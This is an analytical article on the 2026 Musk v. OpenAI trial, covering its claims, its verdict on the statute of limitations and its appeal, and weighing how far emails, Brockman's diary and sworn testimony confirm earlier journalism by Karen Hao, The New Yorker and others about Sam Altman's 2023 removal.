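# What the Musk v. OpenAI trial showed about earlier reporting on OpenAI and Sam Altman

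## What was Musk v. OpenAI, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Musk v. OpenAI, which many news outlets call Musk v. Altman, was a civil lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its long-time investor Microsoft of turning a charity into a business. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026, and Musk lost. Over three weeks, the two sides presented emails, diary entries, text messages and sworn testimony in public. Much of this material concerned two episodes that journalists had been writing about for years: OpenAI's beginning as a nonprofit and later turn to profit, and the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which the company reversed within days.

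### The company and the people

Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI safely and for the benefit of humanity. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing and staff. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to the closing arguments reported in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). In October 2025, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The nonprofit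 became the OpenAI Foundation.

The nonprofit's control of the business made the events of November 2023 possible. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charitable mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Three of the six directors that autumn worked at the company, namely Altman, board chair Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not on the board but played a large part in what followed.

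### The 2023 removal

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to remove Altman. The public part of the affair lasted five days.

- Friday 17 November: Sutskever told Altman of the decision on a video call. The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Murati interim chief executive. It also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.
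- Sunday 19 November: Talks about Altman's return broke down. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed it. So did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.
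- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back too. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took another seat.

People inside OpenAI call the episode "the blip". At the time, the directors gave the public little explanation beyond that one phrase about candour, and reporters spent the next two years trying to reconstruct the rest.

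Musk sued over his donations and OpenAI's turn to profit, not over Altman's removal in November 2023, by which time Musk had been off the board for more than five years. The removal came up at trial because it bore on Altman's credibility, an issue that produced a great deal of sworn testimony about his conduct as a manager. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, returned to the removal to argue that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman, and told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless they believed him. Seetharaman, covering the trial for Reuters, reported that Molo's cross-examination of Altman cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. Altman testified that he considered himself honest and trustworthy in business. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the staff letter as evidence of how the company had regarded him, and its lead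 lawyer complained to reporters of "character assassination".

### What Musk alleged and what OpenAI answered

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. By November he had expanded the complaint to 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged that Musk had supported an independent charity with his money, advice and recruiting, and that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft were turning it into a for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft.

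Most of the 26 claims never came before the jury. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed several, including those Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, which he had no standing to do. She had also offered the parties an early trial on the core dispute, with the remaining claims on hold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that in January 2026 she refused to dismiss the central accusation and sent it to a jury. On the last Friday before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims with the judge's agreement. According to Fortune (2026), that left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In the first, Musk alleged that OpenAI's leaders had accepted money for a charitable purpose and had not used it for that purpose, as they were required to. In the second, he alleged that the defendants had unfairly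 kept a benefit that came from him. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

Molo argued to the jury that Musk's $38 million had created such a trust, and that Microsoft's billions had then let Altman and Brockman enrich themselves while they neglected safety and failed to release their technology openly. He expected the reply that the OpenAI Foundation is now extremely rich, and said that a bank robber who takes a million dollars cannot defend himself by pointing to the hundred million he left behind.

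OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft denied all of Musk's claims. Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge to decide the case without one, arguing that no charitable trust existed and that Musk had no standing to enforce one. At the trial, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that no witness or document showed any condition on Musk's gifts, or any promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit permanently. She added that Musk had joined discussions about a for-profit arm before he left. The defendants also said that Musk, who had launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023, was suing to slow a competitor, and that he had sued too late.

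### How much Musk asked for

Press reports disagree about the money Musk sought, partly because he changed his request less than three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 his lawyers filed a notice asking for disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation, reports the notice's figures as $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. The two upper figures add up to about $134 billion, the number that appeared most often in coverage of the trial.

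Musk's expert witness, the economist Paul Wazzan, calculated the OpenAI range by multiplying the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. On this theory, the money would have gone to Musk.

On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any remedy for his own benefit. The new notice named no sum. It listed five orders that he would seek from the judge if he won:

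- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety, open research and public benefit;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business;
- the surrender to the charity of the equity and other personal gains that Altman and Brockman had made from the for-profit operations;
- the return to the charity of all other gains from the conversion, Microsoft's included;
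- the unwinding of the for-profit conversion itself, which Musk's lawyers called the most fundamental of the five.

Three days later OpenAI (2026) called this a legal ambush. Its lawyers pointed out that under the January theory the nonprofit would have paid Musk more than $100 billion, and that his counsel had confirmed to the judge in March that he wanted the same remedy on every claim. They argued that Musk was now trying to recover money for an organisation he was suing and which the court had already barred him from representing. They added that under California law only a director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director, and that Musk was none of these.

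Articles that say Musk wanted the money for himself and articles that say he wanted it for the nonprofit can both be right, depending on the month they describe. By closing arguments, Bloomberg was reporting that he sought up to $134 billion, payable to the nonprofit. Seetharaman put OpenAI's exposure at about $150 billion, more than the total of the January figures.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

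Nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision on liability and any remedy. She immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims as untimely. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026).

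The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which sets how many years a person has to bring a claim. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for one count, 5 August 2022 for another and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, and the third is three years before he amended his complaint on 14 November 2024. If the harm he complained of in a count dated from before its cut-off, he had sued too late.

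Musk tried to answer this on the witness stand by describing three phases in which he gradually realized that OpenAI was becoming a moneymaking business, the last starting around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this account unpersuasive because his old tweets and emails suggested that he had held the same view years earlier. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the time limit first. The jurors never got past that question, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

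The verdict does not show whether the jury believed Altman, although Molo had said that the defendants could not win unless it did. The jurors answered a question about when Musk's grievance arose. All three cut-off dates fall more than a year before the board dismissed Altman, so testimony about the dismissal had almost no bearing on the answer. A juror could have voted for this verdict whether or not they believed the witnesses who called Altman a liar. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury made no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, explains that such a verdict settles when a court can hear a complaint, not whether the complaint was right.

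The verdict is also a poor test of the earlier reporting. Nobody asked the jury whether a book or magazine article had described OpenAI's boardroom correctly. Even a full decision on the merits would have dealt with legal questions that few of the press accounts depend on, such as whether Musk's donations created a trust. Checking the reporting requires comparing it with the documents and testimony.

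### The appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the ruling set a precedent for looting charities (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He also called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts review questions of law afresh but defer heavily to findings of fact, and when a claim arose is largely a question of fact.

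Part of the lawsuit is still pending in the trial court. Musk's antitrust claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, were among those the judge had held back for a possible second phase. Swift (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex on the day of the verdict, doubted that the first trial had helped these claims, since the judge said she had learned from it that the industry has a lot of competition. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and every other claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026). Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims.

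The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The unfinished claims may be one reason, since a losing party in federal court normally cannot appeal before a final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge enters one on part of it sooner. If the Ninth Circuit does take up the charity claims, it will probably consider only the time limit. A win for Musk there would most likely mean further proceedings in Oakland on the questions the jurors never reached.

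## What did Karen Hao and other journalists say the trial confirmed?

A few days after the verdict, Madeleine Spence of The Times of London interviewed the journalist Karen Hao. Hao had reported on OpenAI since 2019 and published *Empire of AI*, a critical book about the company, in 2025. In *I Saw Up Close the Dark Reality of OpenAI's Race to Create God*, Spence (2026) wrote that Hao had "felt vindicated" as she watched the trial. Hao's own words were milder: "It was good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out."

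Hao was saying that things she already knew had come out in court. It was Spence, her interviewer, who called this vindication, which would also require that people had doubted Hao's reporting and that the evidence was good enough to show them wrong. Spence may only have been describing Hao's mood.

Hao also didn't specify in her remark which discoveries she meant. Just before it, Spence said that the memos, emails and text messages had given a rare view of the company's origins. After it, she turned to Hao's 2019 visit to OpenAI, the creation of the for-profit arm and the decision to build much larger models. Patheos' *The Ideological Pursuit of the Machine God* (2026), a blog post that quotes other parts of the article, adds a story that Hao heard from several former employees. They said that Sutskever, at a retreat in the Sierra Nevada, burned an effigy representing artificial general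 intelligence (AGI), the human-level or better AI that OpenAI wants to build.

None of these passages concerns the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Tech Policy Press interviewed Hao about the dismissal soon after Altman's return, and she covers it at length in the book. She may well have had it in mind, but her remark fits most naturally with OpenAI's early years, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a claim that the trial proved her right about the dismissal.

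Hao also had a book to sell. Spence described *Empire of AI* as published the previous month, presumably meaning the paperback, since the book had first come out a year earlier. Hao knows better than anyone what she found, but she has an obvious interest in saying that the trial confirmed it.

### Hao's three days at OpenAI and the book that followed

Hao got her first look inside OpenAI after her editor at MIT Technology Review suggested a profile, she told Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, an interview for the British news site The Nerve. She recalled that OpenAI was serious enough to deserve a profile, but not so serious that the magazine's senior AI reporter had to write it. Hao had started reporting on AI only in 2018, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

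Hao spent three days at OpenAI's San Francisco office in August 2019, about two weeks after Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in the company. Brockman, then the chief technology officer, told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. At her first meeting, with Brockman and Sutskever, she asked why the problem OpenAI was working on deserved billions of dollars that could go to other good causes. Brockman paused for about twelve seconds. Hao had thought it was an easy question, and after that she began asking many more like it.

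Hao also noticed how closely OpenAI controlled what she saw. As Spence tells it, she had a chaperone everywhere and could not visit certain floors or attend certain meetings. Employees were warned on Slack not to speak to her outside "sanctioned conversations", and a security guard had her photo in case she turned up without approval. Hao told Cadwalladr that such control would have been much more normal at a company, but it struck her as strange at a nonprofit that had promised to be open about its work.

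The main finding of Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI, as she now puts it, was that the company was "ultimately not portraying itself truthfully". According to the profile, OpenAI had won public support and a great deal of money with a story that had little to do with what it was doing. Hao thinks the article was quite kind, but OpenAI disagreed and stopped giving her interviews. She later learned that Altman had emailed the staff about it. In her paraphrase, he said that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, and that they should do good work and prove her wrong instead of starting a public fight that would draw more attention to it.

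Hao saw the secrecy herself, so that part of her profile is well supported. What the secrecy meant is more debatable. OpenAI had announced in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less of its research over time for safety reasons, and an organisation can be guarded without deceiving anyone. To judge whether OpenAI's public story was untruthful, a reader needs to know what its leaders were saying to each other in private. The founders' emails and Brockman's diary are evidence of that kind, which is one reason the trial mattered to Hao's account.

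Hao interviewed more than 250 people for the book, according to Cadwalladr, including former employees, members of Altman's inner circle and low-level AI industry workers around the world. OpenAI did not take part. Hao told Mashable that the company had promised for months to cooperate but never did. Before the book's release, Altman posted that he and OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books, a biography of him by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and a book by the technology writer Ashlee Vance. He added that "some people are so intent on twisting things", without naming Hao. The post did not dispute any specific claim, so it is not evidence of an error in her book.

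Cadwalladr suggested that losing access was probably the best thing that could have happened to Hao, because technology companies feed reporters information in return for favourable stories. Hao said she was alarmed at the time and wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her to find another way in. She now considers access journalism a huge problem, and blames it partly on news outlets' need for scoops to attract readers.

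A reporter whom a company shuts out also has to rely on people who will talk without its permission. Many of them have left the company, some have grievances, and the leaders' side of the story tends to be thin. In Oakland, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all had to answer questions under oath. Their testimony is a more valuable check on a book written without OpenAI's cooperation than on one written with it.

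### Why Hao thinks Altman's character is the smaller problem

Much of the trial, and most of its coverage, focused on whether Altman could be trusted. On 22 May, in front of an audience in London, Cadwalladr asked Hao whether things would be better if Altman were a more upright person. Hao said character matters up to a point. Rivalry, ego and personal grudges drive many of the decisions that AI executives make, she said, and describing them helps readers see that the technology comes from human choices. But she thinks people then become obsessed with whether an executive is good or bad, and whether to replace a bad one with a good one. "The fundamental issue is a structural one," she said. A few people, whoever they are, make decisions for billions of others who have no formal way to give their views or hold them accountable.

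Hao's criticism applies to both attempts to remove Altman, by the directors in 2023 and by Musk in his lawsuit. If she is right, a successor would have had the same power over the same billions of people. Unwinding the for-profit conversion, as Musk also wanted, would have changed the structure, but it would have given more power to the nonprofit's board rather than to the public Hao has in mind.

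Character and structure are harder to separate than Hao suggests. OpenAI already had a nonprofit board that could hold its chief executive accountable by dismissing him, but such a board depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing. The directors' complaints about Altman's candour were therefore about both his character and a structure that could not work without honest information.

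Hao puts her hopes in people who can withhold what AI companies need, such as land and labour. She told Cadwalladr that protests in the United States had stalled more than $100 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, and she praised an open letter to Amazon's leaders signed by over 1,000 employees. She also credited grassroots action with the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She said protests had left OpenAI short of computing power, the public backlash had made investors nervous, and use of Sora had flattened. Hao called the last of these collective consumer action, but it is weak support for her case because people can lose interest in an app without objecting to anything.

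The conversation took place four days after the verdict, but neither Hao nor Cadwalladr mentions the trial in the published version. The subject of Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, makes this less surprising. *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review in The Nation (Deck, 2025), summarises her argument that OpenAI's ambitions go beyond scale or the market, towards becoming a global force that rivals the old colonial powers. Her evidence includes the water and energy that data centres consume, and the personal and copyrighted material that companies collect to train their models. Musk's claims did not concern these issues, so his lawyers had no reason to call witnesses such as people who live near data centres.

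In her newsletter post *ImperialAI*, Cadwalladr had praised Hao for taking a longer view than business reporters, who in her opinion dwell on boardroom plots and the rift between Altman and Musk. The jurors in Oakland heard about those plots and that rift, so the trial could support the parts of Hao's reporting that matter least to her main argument.

The trial does bear on one larger claim of Hao's. She told Big Think that she used to believe OpenAI began with good intentions and later took a dark turn, but now believes there were hints of what it would become from the very beginning. Other reporters have read the founders' emails more gently. Mike Isaac of The New York Times, interviewed for PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), compared them to a time capsule from 2015, when Altman and Musk were telling each other how glad they were to be building AI for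 the better and hardly anyone in the mainstream cared about it. Publishing the documents did not settle how to interpret them, and Hao and Isaac could both be partly right, since warm emails are compatible with private ambition.

### How other journalists read the testimony

Some of the most direct claims that the trial confirmed earlier reporting were about The New Yorker's work, not Hao's. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, the magazine published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had conducted hundreds of interviews, more than a dozen of them with Altman, according to Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). They discussed the investigation with the legal scholar Kate Klonick in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

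On 6 May, jurors watched a video deposition in which Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a safety review of a new model. Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026) noted that the accusation had already featured heavily in The New Yorker and added, "Now it's court testimony." Futurism's *Under Oath* made the same connection and stressed that Murati had spoken under threat of perjury.

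The oath matters because Murati put her name to the charge and risked prosecution if she was lying. But her testimony does not add a second witness, and comparing it with earlier reporting can make the two accounts look more alike than they are. Gizmodo took the name of the model, GPT-4 Turbo, from The New Yorker and the testimony from other outlets' reports, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that Murati had sworn to everything in the magazine's version.

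Other reporters were more restrained. After a week in which former colleagues criticised Musk's temper and technical competence and Altman's honesty, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) said, "These are not new criticisms". On the day of the verdict, Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post told Bennett and Holmes of PBS News Hour that former directors and executives had "reiterated their claims" that Altman was manipulative and had a pattern of lying.

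Most of this testimony reiterated earlier reporting rather than vindicating it. Murati's and Toner's testimony more or less confirms any report that they distrusted Altman, but on whether he lied, it only repeats under oath a charge that he disputed in court, as Fortune (2026) reported. De Vynck saw more value in facts that outsiders had not known in detail, such as the personal investments of OpenAI's leaders, which he thought would help reporters and historians.

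Farrow and Marantz gave their podcast interviews before any witness had testified, so they could not have been claiming that the trial confirmed their work. But Farrow was already comparing it with earlier reporting. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (2026), he praised Hagey and Hao but said there had still been no definitive understanding of the allegations behind Altman's dismissal. Farrow was making a case for his own article, so his claim deserves the same caution as Hao's remark to The Times.

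Lopatto (2026), who was live-blogging for The Verge, reported that Molo raised the New Yorker investigation while cross-examining Altman and said that it "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected. Molo had by then spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, and the judge wanted him to move on. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers also drew on older criticism from Altman's career. Raising the article in court does not corroborate it, because lawyers' questions are not evidence and Molo had got the accusation from the press.

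Reporters could also treat old information as new. Isaac told PBS that people had not known about Musk's idea of housing OpenAI inside Tesla until it came out at the trial. But in March 2024, OpenAI had published an email about attaching the company to Tesla. The slip was easy to make in conversation, but it is a reason to check earlier accounts before crediting the trial with a revelation.

Several journalists drew lessons about the AI industry as a whole. Isaac thought the trial had raised the question of who should steward advanced AI, but he was not sure it had provided an answer. He thought Musk had "kind of" won by airing damaging accusations against Altman shortly before OpenAI's expected stock-market listing, whether or not people believed them. Axios presented the case as a contest over trust in which each man accused the other of bad motives. Musk cast himself as the defender of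 OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and pass that control to his children.

Hayden Field of The Verge went further in an article titled *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*. The witnesses said a lot about two leaders and much less about how anyone runs Google or Anthropic, so the trial is a narrow basis for judging the whole field. The title also implies that the right people would solve the problem, an idea Hao had rejected in London.

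Some of the coverage treated the trial mainly as entertainment. KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* (2026) likened it to a soap opera, and the broadcaster's list of further reading included an article about the cushions people sat on in court. Wachspress (2026), in *More and more, and everyone loses*, an essay for the Oakland Review of Books, described going to the courthouse on the fifth day to find out which of AI's harms most upset the protesters, and finding more cameras than protesters. She had job losses, carbon emissions and plagiarism in mind, which are close to the concerns of Hao's book.

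## What evidence did the trial make public, and how much can it confirm?

Hao and the journalists who said the trial confirmed earlier reporting were referring to a large and mixed body of evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of items over the three weeks. The emails, diary pages and testimony prove different kinds of things, and much of the written material had been public for months or years before the jury saw it.

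### Emails, texts and official records

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exhibits released in the first days of the trial, including the founders' emails and texts, leases, donation letters and tax returns. An email is good evidence of what its author wrote, to whom and when, but much weaker evidence that what they wrote was true. In March 2023, for example, Musk posted online that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. The post became an exhibit, as did a full list of his contributions. Both exhibits are authentic, but Musk's figure was more than two and a half times the total in the documents, which was $38,191,066 according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

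Other exhibits contain secondhand claims. In July 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI and later joined its board, emailed him gossip about a rival laboratory. She said she had heard it from Altman and another friend. The email shows what Zilis told Musk, but it is not evidence about the laboratory.

People also write emails to get something from the reader. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the company structure under discussion could let him become a dictator. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever wrote to thank Musk and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Sutskever may have meant both, but a journalist who had only one of the messages would still give a misleading picture of the relationship.

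In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an order blocking OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that Musk would probably win.

Official records are more reliable, at least on simple facts. OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue. The exhibits also include a list of "undisputed facts", with dates and sums of money that both sides accepted. Readers can check earlier accounts against those dates and sums without deciding which witness to believe.

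### Brockman's diary and the internal memos

Until January 2026, nobody knew that Brockman kept a diary, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Lawyers entered passages from it as exhibits over two days in May. The diary is probably the best evidence in the case of what one founder was thinking in 2017, because Brockman was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote it.

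Still, a diary entry may record a passing mood or an idea the writer dropped the next day. Brockman also used his journal for meeting notes, so some of its words are his record of what other people said. He explained some entries at trial. Lopatto reported his testimony that he and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board, and had decided against it because it felt right for the mission but wrong personally. She connected this with an entry about it being wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. The explanation is plausible, but Brockman gave it more than eight years later, as a defendant with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

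The two internal memos show that Murati and Sutskever had complaints about Altman before his dismissal and did not invent them afterward. Murati set out hers to Altman in September 2022, and Sutskever gave board members his 52-page document in 2023. But the memos do not prove that the complaints were right. Sutskever was making a case to people who had the power to dismiss Altman, and he chose what to include.

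### Testimony before and during the trial

In a deposition, lawyers for both sides can question a witness under oath before the trial. When a witness testifies live at trial, the judge and jury can also watch them answer. In either setting, witnesses can be prosecuted for perjury if they knowingly say something false, but not if they make an honest mistake. It is very hard to prove that a witness who claims not to remember is lying. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Lopatto included "I don't recall" in an imaginary drinking game for the trial.

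The wording of the questions also affects what the testimony can confirm. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, by the technology journalist Alex Heath, quotes part of McCauley's deposition about why Altman was dismissed. The lawyer described six issues in turn, calling two of them a "misrepresentation" by Altman, and McCauley agreed each time, often with a single word. Her agreement is evidence, but the lawyer chose the strong language.

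Witnesses also mix first-hand and second-hand accounts. Toner described a phone call she had with Altman, and then a conversation between Altman and D'Angelo that she only learned about later. Courts generally require witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. Swift reported that at the end of the first week, Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike testimony by Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, because Birchall had no personal knowledge of it. Reporters can use second-hand accounts they trust, which is one reason their stories are often fuller than a court record.

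Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony. Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial, like many others, would come down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors then decided the case on timing, so they never had to say whom they believed.

### What was public before the trial

Both sides had been releasing documents for two years before the trial opened.

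- March 2024: OpenAI published some of Musk's emails in reply to his first lawsuit. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported that Musk had supported a for-profit business and insisted that it raise billions.
- November and December 2024: Musk's lawyers filed more of the founders' emails with his expanded complaint. OpenAI (2024) answered on 13 December with a timeline that quoted emails and texts from 2015 to 2018.
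- October 2025: Sutskever gave his deposition, and a transcript became public within weeks.
- January 2026: The court unsealed thousands of pages. Heath found partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley among them. The diary came out at the same time, along with Brockman's sworn testimony about it, as Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reported.
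- From 29 April 2026: The trial exhibits came out in batches.

Many exhibits were therefore already public. For example, OpenAI had published Musk's November 2015 email suggesting a standard company with a parallel nonprofit, and his July 2017 exchange with Brockman about Chinese AI and a possible change of course, in December 2024. There was also less to learn than the number of exhibits suggests, because The Verge's list, which runs to 1 May, appears to include at least three emails twice under different exhibit numbers.

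The live testimony was new, although several witnesses covered the same ground as in their depositions. At least one document, a text message from Musk, was certainly new because he sent it the night before the trial. After he and Brockman failed to agree on a settlement, Musk wrote that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers made the message public.

The January release is also larger than the trial record, because its documents count as trial evidence only if a lawyer put them before the court. Some of the details that drew attention that month were not evidence. Heath's article quotes long, clearly labelled passages from a filing by Musk's lawyers, including their statement that Microsoft "quietly" invested another $2 billion in March 2021. The investment may well have happened as described, but "quietly" is the lawyers' characterization.

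### How the lawyers and the judge shaped the record

Lawyers pick the passages that help their client. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), posted on 16 January, printed quotations from one of Musk's court filings next to longer passages from the documents it quoted. The filing said Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. According to notes of the September 2017 call, Musk had asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", possibly a type of corporation. He added that the nonprofit should survive in some form. OpenAI was right about this quotation, because the shortened version hid that Musk was discussing a for-profit company.

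The longer passages helped OpenAI less with Brockman's diary. In November 2017, he wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever were still undecided and never accepted the commitment to the nonprofit that Musk wanted. The longer passage shows them weighing several options, but Brockman's sentence is just as awkward for him in context. OpenAI's version also omits part of the entry, with only a mark to show the gap.

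Each side also interpreted the judge's decisions in its own favor. When Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury in January 2026, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances to Musk. Such a ruling means only that a reasonable jury could side with the plaintiff, whether or not the judge would.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided some of what the jury could hear. After Altman returned, OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal, and it kept him as chief executive when the investigation ended. To avoid a "mini-trial" about the investigation, the judge let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The jury could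 therefore hear former directors question Altman's honesty without hearing about the inquiry OpenAI had relied on to keep him.

Other rulings went against Musk. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a series of posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he was leaving in May 2024. She also stopped the lawyers from arguing about whether AI could wipe out humanity, after Musk raised the question on the witness stand. The March order let either side ask her to reconsider if the other "opens the door", so the order is an incomplete guide to what the jury heard.

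### News articles in court

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article on Altman's removal and return was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. Musk's lawyers had questioned McCauley about the article in her deposition and wanted to use that testimony at trial. Reading the article aloud to her did not change the fact that it was hearsay, and the judge refused to let Musk bring it in through a "backdoor". She did allow questions about a 2024 article in The Economist, because Toner and McCauley, the two former directors, had written it themselves.

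This rule makes the trial a better check on the reporting. If the Journal's article had been evidence, the reporting could have appeared to confirm itself. Some of that risk remains, because lawyers used articles to write their questions and witnesses could read the coverage. If McCauley agrees with the Journal on a point a lawyer has just read to her, that is weaker confirmation than if she had raised the point herself.

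An October 2022 article in the technology news site The Information, which reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Microsoft about more funding, became an exhibit at the trial. Musk testified that this article was what really made him worry that he had been the victim of a "bait and switch". He had used the same phrase that month when he texted Altman a link to the article. The judge presumably admitted the article to show its effect on Musk, which the hearsay rule allows, and not to prove that the talks took place.

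The text proves that Musk complained to Altman in October 2022, but not that he had seen no problem before then. He had an obvious reason to say he hadn't, because October 2022 falls after all three cut-off dates for his claims. In September 2020, he had already posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Connecticut Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt took Musk through his old emails and texts to show that he had known about the for-profit plans. According to the March order, Musk had also given the court a later date, saying he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture.

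The exchange modestly supports The Information's reporting. Altman replied to Musk that "this feels bad" and that OpenAI had needed the capital, and he did not dispute the article.

### Whether the trial adds a second witness

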